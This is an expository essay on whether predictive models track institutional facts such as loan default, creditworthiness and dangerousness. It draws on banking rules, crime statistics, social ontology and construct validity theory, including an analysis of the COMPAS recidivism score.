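# Predicting Institutional Facts: Whether Models Can Track Creditworthiness, Dangerousness and Similar Properties

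## Labels, constructs and facts that depend on institutions

Banks, courts, insurers and welfare agencies use statistical models to predict what will happen to people or what they will do, and then treat them according to the prediction. Some of the predicted events, such as cardiac arrests and floods, can happen without any rules about them, but nobody could be in default on a loan, on parole or eligible for a benefit without rules that make it so. Philosophers use the term "institutional fact" for a fact that holds only because of some rule or collective practice. Predicting institutional facts raises a problem that predicting floods does not, because the organization that uses the model may also define the outcome, keep the records of it and act on the people whose outcomes it predicts.

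### A lender and ten borrowers

A lender wants to know each applicant's chance of default. Its files on earlier borrowers contain what it knew on the day of each application, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job. These are the features. The files also contain what happened later, recorded as 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. This recorded outcome is the label. A computer searches for a formula that turns the features into a number as close as possible to the label, and the lender applies the formula to new applicants.

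The procedure doesn't require the lender to know why people default. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace the idea to the astronomer Edmund Halley. In 1693 he turned Breslau's birth and death records into a table of survival by age, and used it to calculate a fair price for a life annuity, a yearly payment that stops when the buyer dies. Halley had no theory of death and relied on past patterns continuing, as the insurance industry has done ever since.

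Suppose the lender tries its formula on ten borrowers whose loans have run their course. Five of them have a score of 0.2, meaning a 20% chance of default, and five have 0.6. One of the low scorers defaulted, and three of the high scorers did. The formula is therefore calibrated on these ten: among cases given a probability of p, the outcome occurs in a share p of them. (A serious check would need thousands of loans.)

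A lender that ignored the files and gave all ten people a score of 0.4 would also be calibrated, since four of the ten defaulted. But its scores would not separate defaulters from repayers. Analysts usually measure this ability, called discrimination, by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random case with the outcome ranks above a random case without it. Four defaulters and six repayers make 24 pairs. With the original scores, the defaulter ranks higher in 12 pairs and lower in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Ties count half, so the AUC is 17 out of 24, or 0.71. Coin-flipping would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

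Squared error is sensitive to both qualities, and lower values are better. It is the squared difference between each borrower's score and label, averaged over all borrowers. A defaulter with a score of 0.2 adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 to the sum, and a repayer with the same score adds only 0.04.

| Scores given | Calibrated? | AUC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.6 | Yes | 0.71 | 0.20 |
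| 0.4 for everyone | Yes | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 or 0.3 (all scores halved) | No | 0.71 | 0.25 |

Halving every score would not change the ranking, so the AUC would stay the same. But the lender would expect two defaults where four occur, and its squared error would be slightly higher than if it had ignored the files. A model can therefore be accurate in one sense but not in others.

### What the label stands for

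The label is an entry in a file, while the target is the property that the model is said to predict. Lenders often call the target creditworthiness, which is a broader property than the file supports. Creditworthiness is a construct, meaning that nobody can observe it directly and people have to infer it from things they can observe. *Mindsets and Management* (2025) gives the usual definition, the ability and willingness to repay, and ties it to the "3 C's" of American lending, which were capital, capacity and character. Lenders regarded assessing creditworthiness as something of an art until the 1950s, when Bill Fair and Earl Isaac turned the assessment into a statistical score.

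The score made the judgment calculable, but it doesn't show whether a borrower is willing to repay. A borrower who loses her job and a borrower who has the money but keeps it are both labeled 1, for default. A borrower whose brother pays the arrears is labeled 0. Hardt and Recht mention predicting default as a recognized test of a measure of creditworthiness. They add that this test more or less equates good measurement with predictive accuracy, and that validity involves more than that.

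Developers also choose labels for convenience. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) describes earlier fieldwork with an American data science team that matched lenders with people who had damaged or thin credit histories. The team turned matching into a classification task and selected borrowers with credit scores above 500. A credit score is already the output of somebody else's model, so the team was dividing borrowers by an older prediction.

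### Rain and default

A weather forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%. Whether water falls does not depend on the weather office's definitions, on whether anyone records the result, or on how many people take umbrellas. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) wrote in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that forecasts of the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit. In his parable of a sound bank in 1932, however, a rumor of insolvency made the bank insolvent once enough depositors believed it.

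*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that the standard theory of machine learning assumes the process generating the data is unaffected by any model's predictions. That assumption is safe for rain, as it is for the comet, but it may not be for default. Merton's contrast covers only part of the reason, because he was concerned with how people react to a prediction. Default can also depend on an institution's rules and on its records, which need separate treatment because each can mislead a lender in a different way.

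**Definitional dependence** means that an institution's rules determine what counts as the outcome. The Basel Committee (2022), a body of bank supervisors, sets the international standard for banks that estimate their own credit risk. Under this standard, a borrower is in default when the bank considers full repayment unlikely without steps such as seizing collateral, or when a material debt is more than 90 days past due. For retail loans, a national supervisor may extend the 90 days to as many as 180. Banks must use this definition both to record defaults and to estimate their probability, so the label and the prediction both depend on it.

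Changing the definition of default can change the formula's measured performance on the ten borrowers even if their payments stay the same. Suppose the four defaulters were at most 95, 100, 130 and 210 days late, and the last had a score of 0.6. Under a 180-day rule, only that borrower is a defaulter. The formula still implies four defaults, so it is no longer calibrated. However, its AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.78, and its squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.18. Giving everyone a score of 0.1 under this rule would lower the squared error further, to 0.09.

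Institutions also control parts of the definition other than the day count. The Basel Committee's signs that a borrower is unlikely to pay include several acts by the bank itself, such as selling the loan at a material credit-related loss or filing for the borrower's bankruptcy. Definitions also differ by purpose. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, the standard threshold for "non-performing" loans is 90 days even where the threshold for default is 180. A retail loan 120 days late can therefore be non-performing without being in default.

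Regulators revise these lines. When a bank buys a firm's invoices and takes on the risk that customers will not pay, a single late invoice may stay in a special category for a limited time. In May 2026 the European Banking Authority, the European Union's banking regulator, raised that limit from 30 days to 90, according to *The EBA amends Guidelines on the definition of default* (2026). It kept the threshold of a 1% loss of present value when a troubled borrower's debt is restructured, partly because changing it would require banks to redevelop and revalidate their models.

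**Recording dependence** means that the institution's actions determine which outcomes anyone notices and records. The records may change even while the rule stays fixed. Crime is the standard case, because an offense enters police data only if the police receive a report of it or discover it themselves, and then record it. The United States also runs a large household survey that asks people about crimes against them, whether or not they went to the police. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) gives the survey's 2024 rate of serious violence (rape or sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault) as 8.9 victimizations per 1,000 people aged 12 or older. The rate for victimizations that victims said were reported to the police was 5.3. The national estimate based on police records was 3.7 per 1,000 residents.

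These figures can't simply be subtracted from each other, because the police estimate includes homicide and crimes against young children, which the survey leaves out, and the survey's margins of error are wide. Still, the cases missing from police records are clearly not a random sample. Police learned of 73% of robberies but only 24% of rapes and sexual assaults, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*. A model trained on police records to predict "violence" would learn from data that overrepresents robbery. It might also learn the wrong trend, because the survey rate jumped from 5.6 to 9.8 between 2021 and 2022, while the police-based rate went from 3.8 to 4.0.

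Survey estimates of crime depend on the questionnaire, so they should not be treated as the plain truth against which to correct police figures. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports 138.0 property crimes per 1,000 households for 2024, using the government's redesigned questionnaire. The old questionnaire had given 97.6 for the same year. Both figures came from asking households, and the change of questionnaire alone raised the rate by about two fifths. Truman and Tapp warn that the two series are not comparable.

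**Causal dependence** means that the institution's treatment of a person changes what that person goes on to do. Imagine a woman who borrows $1,000 for a year and can set aside $1,300 by the end of it. At 20% interest she owes $1,200 and repays. At 40% she owes $1,400 and cannot repay in full. If the lender charges 20% to people with low risk scores and 40% to people with high ones, her score determines whether she repays, and either score would look right afterward. Computer scientists call prediction performative when using the model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. A high score can also make default less likely, for example if it leads the lender to offer a smaller loan that the borrower can manage.

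How often lenders cause the defaults they fear is an empirical question that raw figures cannot answer. Critics accuse digital lenders in Kenya of charging more than 100% a year, and Mwesigwa and colleagues report default rates there as high as 40%. Expensive credit may well cause borrowers to default. But a lender that expects to lose four loans in ten also has to charge a lot to stay in business. Some borrowers also switch SIM cards, which serve as their identity, or take out new digital loans to refinance old ones.

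A single decision can affect a label in several ways. When a bank grants a struggling customer an extension, it gives her time to find the money, which can help cause repayment. Depending on its policy, the bank may also reset the count of days past due, a practice called re-ageing, which changes the label directly. The Basel Committee requires banks to have documented policies on re-ageing, including a maximum number of re-ageings per loan. A data scientist who later finds a 0 in the file cannot tell from it whether the customer recovered or the bank reset the count.

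### A scale with two ends

"Institutional" and "natural" are best understood as the ends of a scale. Cancer cells divide regardless of what doctors write about them, but a tumor's diagnosis and stage depend on criteria that professional bodies set and revise. Even a weather office has to decide how much water in the gauge counts as rain. Marriage is near the institutional end, because being married consists of little more than having met conditions set by law or custom.

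Default seems to depend partly on institutional rules and partly on facts independent of them. Mwesigwa and colleagues write that risk is "not a naturally occurring measurable attribute" but a historically contingent construct. That seems right for the category and the score, but less convincing for the money repaid. When the threshold in the example moved from 90 days to 180, three people stopped being defaulters, but the lender had received no more money. The European Banking Authority also says its change to the invoice rule lowers the risk of "incorrect default classifications". If default were only what the rule picked out, a correctly applied rule could never misclassify anyone. Presumably the regulator intends the rule to identify a real difficulty in paying, which it sometimes fails to do.

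A model can therefore be right about quite different things. Suppose a borrower with a score of 0.6 defaults, as three in five such borrowers do. The score may reflect that her income was too unstable to carry the debt, that her branch is quick to declare late customers unlikely to pay where another would have waited, or only that people with her features get the 40% interest rate. Any of these patterns could produce the same calibration, AUC and squared error on last year's loans. If the lender cuts its rates, it will find out part of what the model got right, because a formula based on unstable incomes would still be useful, but one based only on the interest rate would not.

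## How a rule turns events into an institutional fact

Default depends partly on rules and partly on whether money arrives. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *On Brute Facts* (1958) gives an early account of how rules and events combine, using the example of a grocer's bill. A customer orders potatoes, and the grocer delivers them and sends the bill. The customer admits all this but, citing David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is", denies that it shows he owes anything. Anscombe answers that, in a society that buys and sells, the debt consists of the order, the delivery and the bill, and no further fact is needed.

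In her account, the institution of buying and selling is the background that lets people speak of debts. But "I owe the grocer" does not describe that institution, just as "I gave someone a shilling" does not describe a country's currency.

She uses "brute" as a relative term. Leaving potatoes at a house is brute compared with supplying the customer, supplying the customer is brute compared with the debt, and the debt is brute compared with the customer's solvency. A credit file has similar layers. A transfer that never arrived underlies a missed installment, missed installments underlie a default, and defaults underlie a bad credit history.

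The lower facts are normally enough to establish the higher one, but there are exceptions. If the order and delivery are scenes in an amateur film, the customer owes nothing, even if he later eats the potatoes. In a real sale, he still owes the money even if he loses everything he owns and goes to prison. Anscombe thought nobody could list every exception in advance, because a further circumstance can always change how we understand an exception. Bank regulators have to attempt such a list anyway, which is one reason their definitions of default are long.

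### "X counts as Y"

John Searle turned the contrast between brute and institutional facts into a general theory. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle explains that some rules create the activity they regulate. Without the rules of football, people could kick a ball into a net, but nobody could score a goal. Such rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, being 91 days late with a material debt (X) counts as default (Y) under the European Union's capital rules (C). The formula can also be applied to its own results. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence may count as a promise, a promise of the right sort counts as a contract, and one sort of contract counts as a marriage.

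The Y term usually names a status with a function attached, which Searle calls a status function. A 20-euro note can pay for lunch only because people accept it as money, whereas a knife cuts because of its shape. Searle argues that all status functions consist of powers such as rights, duties and permissions. People who recognize these powers have reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. For example, a bank that must treat a loan as defaulted has new obligations toward its supervisor, whatever its managers want.

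In his later work, Searle came to hold that declarations, or representations that work like them, create and maintain every institutional fact. Assertions are meant to match the world and orders are meant to change it, but in a declaration the speaker makes something so by representing it as so. For example, a chairman adjourns a meeting by saying "the meeting is adjourned."

He had two reasons for going beyond the original formula. First, people can create a status without any prior rule, as when colleagues start putting off decisions until Sally arrives and so make her the boss. Second, a status may have no object to attach to. Most money is now only an entry on a bank's computers, and a change in how much a customer has is just a change to the entry.

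A bank's records of default do not always make themselves true. If a borrower is 100 days late with a material amount and the database has a 0 for her, meaning no default, the 0 is false. Legislators declared what counts as default once, for every borrower, when they adopted the rule. Since then, whether a borrower is in default has depended on how many days late she is and how much is overdue.

### What sets a rule up, and what keeps it going

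Brian Epstein's *Social Ontology* (2025) separates theories of how people construct a social category from theories of what they have constructed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) compares this with the difference between what a word means and what gives it that meaning. In Epstein's terms, a borrower's 91 days of lateness ground the fact that she is in default. The actions of legislators and regulators anchor the rule, meaning they put it in place. Anscombe's remark about the shilling already came close to this distinction, because she kept the institution out of the facts that make up the debt.

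A category can be socially constructed without its members depending on social facts, and its members can depend on social facts without the category being socially constructed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Epstein regards a crowd as grounded in social facts although nobody had to construct the category. Some commodity money is a socially constructed category whose members need no social facts to belong to it. Philosophers disagree about how sharp the distinction is, but it is useful to anyone reading a default rate. The rate can rise because more people pay late or because a regulator changes the definition of default, and a lender needs new information about its borrowers only if more people are paying late.

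Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala give a different account, in which institutions are rules that people have an incentive to follow as long as others do. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, sets out their example of property to attack it. In a version with invented payoffs, two herders want to use one pasture. A herder who grazes alone gets 2, a herder who stays away gets 1, and if both graze they fight and each gets 0. Both follow the rule "graze if you arrived first, and otherwise stay away". The first to arrive would get 1 instead of 2 by staying away, and the other would get 0 instead of 1 by grazing. Neither gains by breaking the rule alone, so the rule is an equilibrium. For Hindriks and Guala, "property" is a name for such an arrangement, and "counts as" rules reduce to ordinary instructions about what to do in given circumstances.

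Searle replies that the instructions contain no rights, since an owner may use the land but doesn't have to. Searle also argues that a promise binds a person even if most other people break theirs. Property in the American West came from a federal law rather than an equilibrium. The Homestead Act of 1862 gave 160 acres to settlers who built a house and farmed the land for five years, and families cheated by claiming adjacent plots.

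Searle seems right that a list of mutually convenient actions does not explain what a right is. But Hindriks and Guala better explain why people keep applying a rule, and the labels depend on how people apply it. A bank has some reason to delay recording a default, since bad loans tie up capital and worry investors. Supervisors' inspections give it a reason to record the default on time. If the inspections lapsed, the definition of default would stay the same, but the labels might slowly change.

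The philosopher Ásta starts from individual acts of classification, in which people confer a status on someone, often while trying to track a different property that she calls the base property. A baseball umpire tries to track the path of the ball, but the call makes the pitch a strike, so it is still a strike in the game even if the umpire misjudges the path. The same distinction between status and base property applies to a judge's declaration that a defendant is dangerous, and to one part of the European definition of default.

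### Default under Article 178

Article 178 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation contains the same two tests as the Basel Committee's standard, the 90-day count and the bank's judgment that the borrower is unlikely to pay. A borrower that meets either test is in default.

Counting the days overdue involves more choices than setting the limit at 90. *Article 178 Default of an obligor*, in the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, still lets supervisors use 180 days for some loans, including those secured on homes. The EU has since removed that option in amendments published on EUR-Lex, its online law library. Supervisors also decide how large an overdue amount must be to count as material.

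The number of defaults can differ from the number of people who failed to pay. Under *Article 178 Default of an obligor*, an overdraft becomes overdue when the customer exceeds her limit or when the bank tells her of a new limit below what she already owes, so a bank can make a customer overdue by cutting her limit. The bank may also apply the definition of default to each retail loan separately, so one person can be in default on a credit card but not on a car loan. A borrower who recovers and later meets either test again has defaulted twice.

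The judgment test makes a forecast part of the outcome. A borrower who has never missed a payment can be in default because her bank "considers" her unlikely to pay. In Epstein's terms, legislators anchored the rule, and the bank's opinion is among the facts that ground the default. A model trained on these labels is therefore partly predicting whether the bank will later consider the borrower unlikely to pay. If loan officers consult the model's score when making that judgment, the score begins to influence the outcome it is meant to predict.

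The article lists events that banks must treat as signs that a borrower is unlikely to pay. These include a write-down because the borrower's credit quality has fallen, the borrower's own request for bankruptcy protection, and an agreement to easier terms that is "likely to result in a diminished financial obligation". To apply the last of these, a bank must make a further forecast.

For this last sign, the European Banking Authority uses a threshold of a 1% loss in present value. Suppose a struggling customer owes €10,000 today on a loan at 5% interest, and the bank lets her pay three months from now at no extra charge. Discounted at 5% a year, the later payment is worth €9,879 today, a loss of 1.2%, so she is in default. If the bank had given her two months, the payment would be worth €9,919, a loss of 0.8%, and the extension alone would not put her in default.

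Whether to keep that threshold was a political question as well as a technical one. When EU legislators amended Article 178, they instructed the authority to revise its guidelines to take account of the need to encourage "proactive, preventive and meaningful debt restructuring", and to consider giving banks enough flexibility over what counts as a diminished obligation. The EBA Banking Stakeholder Group (2025), the authority's advisory panel of banks, consumers and others, was split. Some members proposed changing the definition, while others warned that this could weaken the protections against excessive risk-taking introduced after the financial crisis.

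The European Banking Authority kept the threshold in its May 2026 amendments. The official translations came out on 16 July, and the amended guidelines apply from 19 October, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes official translation of amended guidelines* (2026). From that date, the longer limit for late invoices can change whether some firms that owe money on them count as in default, even if the timing of their payments stays the same.

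### One loan book under several rules

An invented loan book illustrates the size of such an effect. A bank has made 1,000 loans of €10,000 each, and all of them have ended. The borrower's longest delay in paying was at most 30 days on 930 loans, 31 to 90 days on 30, 91 to 180 days on 25, and more than 180 days on 15. The bank lost €6,000 on each of the loans in the last group, or €90,000 in total. All the other borrowers eventually paid in full.

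| Default means more than | Defaults | Default rate | Average loss per default | Loss per loan made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days late | 70 | 7.0% | €1,286 | €90 |
| 90 days late | 40 | 4.0% | €2,250 | €90 |
| 180 days late | 15 | 1.5% | €6,000 | €90 |

The payments are the same in every row. As with the ten borrowers earlier, a model that is right on average under the 90-day rule would predict too many defaults under the 180-day rule. But a model that predicted the bank's losses in euros would need no correction, because the higher average loss per default exactly offsets the lower default rate.

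The judgment test adds another source of variation. Suppose the bank uses the 90-day rule, but its staff also look at the 30 borrowers who were 31 to 90 days late and judge ten of them unlikely to pay. The bank now has 50 defaults and a rate of 5.0%. All ten later repaid, but they were still in default when the staff made that judgment, because the rule refers to what the bank considers likely and not to what happens later. If the staff had judged all 30 likely to pay, the rate would have been 4.0%.

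In real life, payments would not stay fixed for long after such a change. A bank that expects fewer recorded defaults may lend more or chase late payers less. The invented figures leave out such reactions to isolate the definition's own effect.

### Statuses and dispositions

"Default" refers to an event or a borrower's condition. "Creditworthiness" and "dangerousness" seem to refer to something about the person, and both are ambiguous in the same way.

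EU law describes a borrower's rating as the bank's assessment of the "ability and willingness to contractually perform despite adverse economic conditions". This describes a disposition, a property that concerns what would happen under certain conditions, like the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops. A business too weak to survive a recession is a poor risk, even if it repays its loan because no recession comes.

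Once the bank has assigned a rating, the business also has a status. The rating may affect how much the business can borrow and at what interest rate, and it affects how much capital the bank must hold. This fits Searle's account well, because the rating creates permissions and obligations that the business's cash flow alone would not.

Under the same EU amendments, banks must estimate the probability of default for each rating grade from the average share of borrowers who defaulted within a year in the past. The estimate therefore depends on the definition of default in Article 178. If legislators changed the threshold to 180 days, the probability for a given grade would fall, although the borrowers in that grade would be no more able or willing to pay. Past defaults also reflect only the conditions that occurred. The rules partly correct for this by requiring data that include both good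 and bad years.

A borrower's disposition to repay also depends partly on the loan. The woman in the earlier example could repay at 20% interest but not at 40%, so she was disposed to repay only the first loan. "Contractually perform" has no meaning without a contract, and the bank writes most of it. Calling a borrower a good risk for a particular loan is therefore more accurate than calling her creditworthy without qualification.

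Legal dangerousness is also both a disposition and a status. The disposition concerns what a person would do if free, to whom and in what circumstances. A court confers the status by finding the person dangerous, which gives the state powers over them, such as detention or supervision. On Ásta's account, the court tries to track the disposition, but its finding confers the status whether or not it succeeds. Some people have the status without the disposition, and many violent people never come before a court.

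Words like "dangerous" therefore seem to cover both a status and a disposition, and a model's developers have to say which they mean. A court's decision can prove a prediction of the status wrong, but it is only someone else's estimate of the disposition. A model might predict court findings almost perfectly by learning the habits of judges who are poor at recognizing violent people.

### Whether institutions can be wrong about their own categories

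An institution that creates a category by accepting a rule may seem unable to be mistaken about that category. Amie Thomasson defends a version of this idea in *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003), arguing that people have privileged knowledge of the institutional categories they create, which protects them from certain kinds of ignorance and error. Unlike zoologists, who could discover that whales are not fish whatever sailors believed, EU legislators could not discover that the real line for default had been 110 days all along, because the only line was the one they drew.

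This protection covers only the conditions for belonging to a category, not judgments about who meets them, so a bank can still miscount the days. It also extends only to the people whose acceptance keeps the rule in place, so a new employee or a foreign analyst can misread the rule.

Rule-makers can also fail to foresee whom their own words will cover. A company that pays each invoice three weeks late may always have some amount overdue, because new invoices fall due before it has paid the old ones. If days overdue are counted from the total alone, the count could pass 90 without any invoice being more than three weeks overdue. Regulators who notice this were right about what the rule was but did not foresee that it would cover such firms. Thomasson's argument does not rule out that kind of mistake.

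Muhammad Ali Khalidi divides social categories into three groups, which helps show where the protection applies. Recessions and racism can exist in a society where nobody has the concept of either. Money and war require people to have attitudes toward money or war in general, but not toward every instance, so a banknote that falls behind a cabinet at the mint is money even if nobody ever sees it. Someone is a prime minister or a permanent resident only if that particular person is recognized as one.

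The two tests in Article 178 fall into different groups. Default by day count resembles money, since the rule has to exist but nobody has to notice that a particular borrower has passed day 90. Default by judgment is closer to being prime minister, since there is no default without the bank's opinion about that borrower. Being unable to pay one's debts is more like a recession, because a household could be in that position in a country whose regulators had never defined default. A bank therefore has the most authority over the facts when its own opinion makes the borrower a defaulter, and none over whether the household can pay.

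Some philosophers object that although a recession can occur without anyone noticing, what counts as a recession may still depend on how people define it. Economists who require two consecutive quarters of falling output will find more recessions than those who require three. The objection is fair, but the choice of definition does not change which quarters output fell in, just as the choice of rule does not change when payments arrived in the invented loan book.

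Rules are also often vague, which is a further difficulty for infallibility. Article 178 gives a number of days but doesn't say what probability counts as "unlikely". Two experienced loan officers can know the rule by heart and still disagree about a borrower with a 40% chance of paying late and a smaller chance of never paying. According to *Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026), philosophers have neglected such cases because they widely assume that collective attitudes fix who belongs to a social category. On that assumption, the people who hold those attitudes should be able to know infallibly who belongs. The loan officers evidently cannot, even if neither has misunderstood anything.

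### Sorting people differently from the institution

Researchers need not sort people the way an institution does, even where the institution has the final say on whom it has classified. One argument for this in the philosophy of social science begins with the finality of official decisions. In many countries, prosecutors cannot retry an acquitted defendant even if proof of guilt appears later, because the courts value finality. A historian or a neighbor can still change their mind about what happened.

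A criminologist who wants to know why people steal needs to study thieves, including those who escaped conviction, and leave out people who were wrongly convicted. General patterns are more likely to hold among people who did the same thing than among a mixture of thieves and innocent people. A colleague who studies how courts work would want the list of convictions, including the mistaken ones.

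The argument also covers why institutions amend their definitions. In rugby, a referee can award a penalty try when a foul prevents a probable one, so the official count of tries includes some in which nobody put the ball down. The sport's authorities could have compensated the team by awarding the points under another name, which would have left the definition of a try unchanged. Someone studying which physical skills produce tries would do well to exclude penalty tries.

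The dispute over restructured loans follows the same pattern. EU legislators wanted banks to help struggling customers early. They could encourage this by letting banks grant larger concessions before a loan counts as defaulted, or by keeping the definition of default and lowering the capital that banks must hold against restructured loans. Both could have a similar effect on a bank's incentives, but the first would change some labels in the training data from default to non-default. A data scientist unaware of the change might conclude that borrowers had become more reliable.

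This is a good argument against adopting official categories automatically, but it doesn't show that we can do without institutions altogether. "Theft" has no meaning without some law or custom of property, so the criminologist's category still depends on rules, even though it doesn't depend on verdicts. And a bank that must hold capital according to its rate of regulatory default needs to forecast that rate, however awkward the definition is.

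In older statistical models, a researcher who studies how families affect children's schooling has to turn family life into variables, such as the number of parents at home, which requires a view of what a family is. A neural network can work directly from raw material, such as messages between relatives, and form its own internal representation. Some social scientists have therefore hoped that neural networks make almost no assumptions about what exists in the social world.

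The hope is only partly justified. Somebody has to collect the messages, and a research assistant who gathers them from parents and grandparents but not from close friends has already decided who belongs to the family. The network's design can also contain assumptions. If it processes a company's decisions only from the chief executive down, it may be unable to represent a chief executive who defers to her managers. More general designs reduce that problem, but people still have to choose the data.

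In lending, the strongest assumption is in the label. Suppose the bank trains two identical networks on the complete account histories of its 1,000 borrowers, with no hand-picked variables. One network gets its labels from the 90-day rule and the other from the 180-day rule, so 25 borrowers are labeled 1 for the first network and 0 for the second. Neither network receives any definition of default apart from its labels, so each learns to predict default as its regulator defined it.

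## Whether the label measures what its name says

Neither of the two networks in the last example could learn from its labels whether default is a good stand-in for creditworthiness. American courts face a similar problem with COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that uses official records and interviews to score a defendant's risk of recidivism, or return to crime, from 1 to 10. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, report that the tool's documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition leaves out burglars the police never catch and includes innocent people they arrest by mistake.

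Psychologists faced the same difficulty with tests of anxiety and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. They used the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is named after.

### Anxiety and sweating palms

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate about a test before publishing it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by committee members Cronbach and Meehl, explains the committee's main new idea, construct validity. In the paper's example, an employer who asks applicants to manipulate blocks cares about this skill only as a predictor of good work, and can check the scores against later performance. Construct validity matters instead when nobody accepts any single outcome as an adequate definition of the property being measured.

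In their main example, students' scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) People can use the test to predict sweating without interpreting this result. But the conclusion that the test measures proneness to anxiety is open to dispute, because it might measure academic ambition instead.

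The two interpretations lead to different expectations, so further studies can help choose between them. In the example, scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and 0.55 with how badly the students think after painful electric shocks. Scores barely correlate with the students' career aims, which makes ambition a less likely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. They held that this network gives the construct its meaning and that a test's results should fit it.

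They treated validity as a matter of degree and tried to estimate upper and lower bounds for it. Suppose scores on a creativity test have a correlation of 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the researcher's definition of creativity excludes. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the scores also have a correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, squaring gives a tentative minimum of 36% for the share that creativity explains. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation.

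A measure can also become better than the standard that first justified it. People judged temperature by touch before they had thermometers, and they accepted mercury thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch. Thermometers proved more consistent than touch, and physicists found a theory that explained their readings, so nobody today would use touch to correct a thermometer. A risk score could in principle improve on arrests in the same way, but its developers would need other evidence about offending, such as confidential surveys. If they check the score only against arrests, they will count every disagreement as an error in the score.

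### Consequences and causes

In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, treated whether a test measures a characteristic as a scientific question and whether people should use it for some purpose as an ethical one. By 1995 he had brought both questions under a single concept of validity. He wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and the actions people base on them, rather than to the test itself, and that the social consequences of testing are part of the evidence for judging it.

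In Messick's account, harm counts against a test's validity only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement. The test may leave out part of the construct, or the scores may depend on something outside it. For example, if a history test uses difficult prose, weak readers may get low scores even when they know the history. If they get low scores because they don't know the history, any resulting harm is a problem for social policy.

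Whether a factor is irrelevant depends on what the scores are supposed to mean. Difficult prose in a history test is acceptable if the scores are meant to predict performance in a job that requires both history and reading. Similarly, how heavily the police patrol a street helps to predict arrests, but it should not affect a measure of how often people there offend. Adding patrol levels to a model could therefore improve its predictions of arrests but make it a worse measure of offending.

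Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Correlation is not enough. The loudness of thunder may correlate almost perfectly with the brightness of lightning, because both depend on the electrical discharge and its distance, but a microphone does not measure the brightness, because the brightness does not cause its readings.

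Under this definition, accurate prediction is not enough to justify a risk score as a measurement. An arrest next year cannot cause a score today, so if COMPAS measures anything in this sense, it must be something already present in the defendant, such as a disposition to offend, that affects both the score and later behavior. A high AUC does not prove that people have such a disposition, because a model can predict arrests from anything that correlates with them.

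The label, however, meets this definition easily. Offending exists, and people who offend more tend to give the police more reason to arrest them. Arrests are therefore a valid measure of offending by this standard, even if the police catch one group of offenders twice as often as another. The definition covers only whether a measure responds to the right property, and a court also needs to know what else affects the measure and by how much.

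### Seven checks on a recidivism score

Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to computer science. They treat validity as a matter of degree, as Cronbach and Meehl did, and distinguish seven aspects of it.

A measure has face validity if its results look plausible. COMPAS probably has it, because it draws on several criminological theories. But face validity is weak evidence that a score measures what its name says, since officials may find the score plausible only because they share its designers' assumptions.

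Content validity is more demanding, because the measure has to cover the whole construct and nothing else. An arrest label does neither, since it leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes false arrests. A model should also combine factors in a way that matches how they are related in reality. Outsiders can't easily check this for COMPAS, because its full mathematical details are not readily available.

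The inputs to a risk score, like the label, can fail to measure what their names suggest. COMPAS uses information about criminal associates, on the theory that people learn criminal behavior from those around them. A questionnaire for probationers in New York included the answer "not a member but associates with gang members." A youth worker and a getaway driver could both truthfully choose it, although the theory applies only to the driver. Asking whether a person's friends "encourage" crime would narrow the category, but interviewers could then disagree about what counts as encouragement. Age at first conviction is much easier to record consistently.

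Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this comparison is useful only if researchers have already validated the other measures. COMPAS would probably agree with rival tools that also rely on arrests, but this agreement would not reveal the errors they share because of that reliance.

To test discriminant validity, researchers check whether a measure has picked up a different construct. For recidivism scores, they could compare people who report the same amount of offending but live in areas with different levels of policing. If those in heavily policed areas get higher scores, the scores partly measure policing.

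Predictive validity has a narrower meaning here than in most of machine learning. It requires scores to predict outcomes that are related to the construct but that the developers did not build into the measure. Predicting next year's arrests with a model trained on last year's arrests does not count. A better test would be whether high scorers later admit to more crimes in a confidential survey.

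Hypothesis validity is similar to predictive validity, and Jacobs and Wallach admit that the boundary between them is unclear. It requires the scores to support substantial claims about the construct, such as the claim that people offend less as they grow older. A tool that calculates its scores partly from age could reproduce this pattern automatically, so researchers need to choose claims that the formula does not guarantee.

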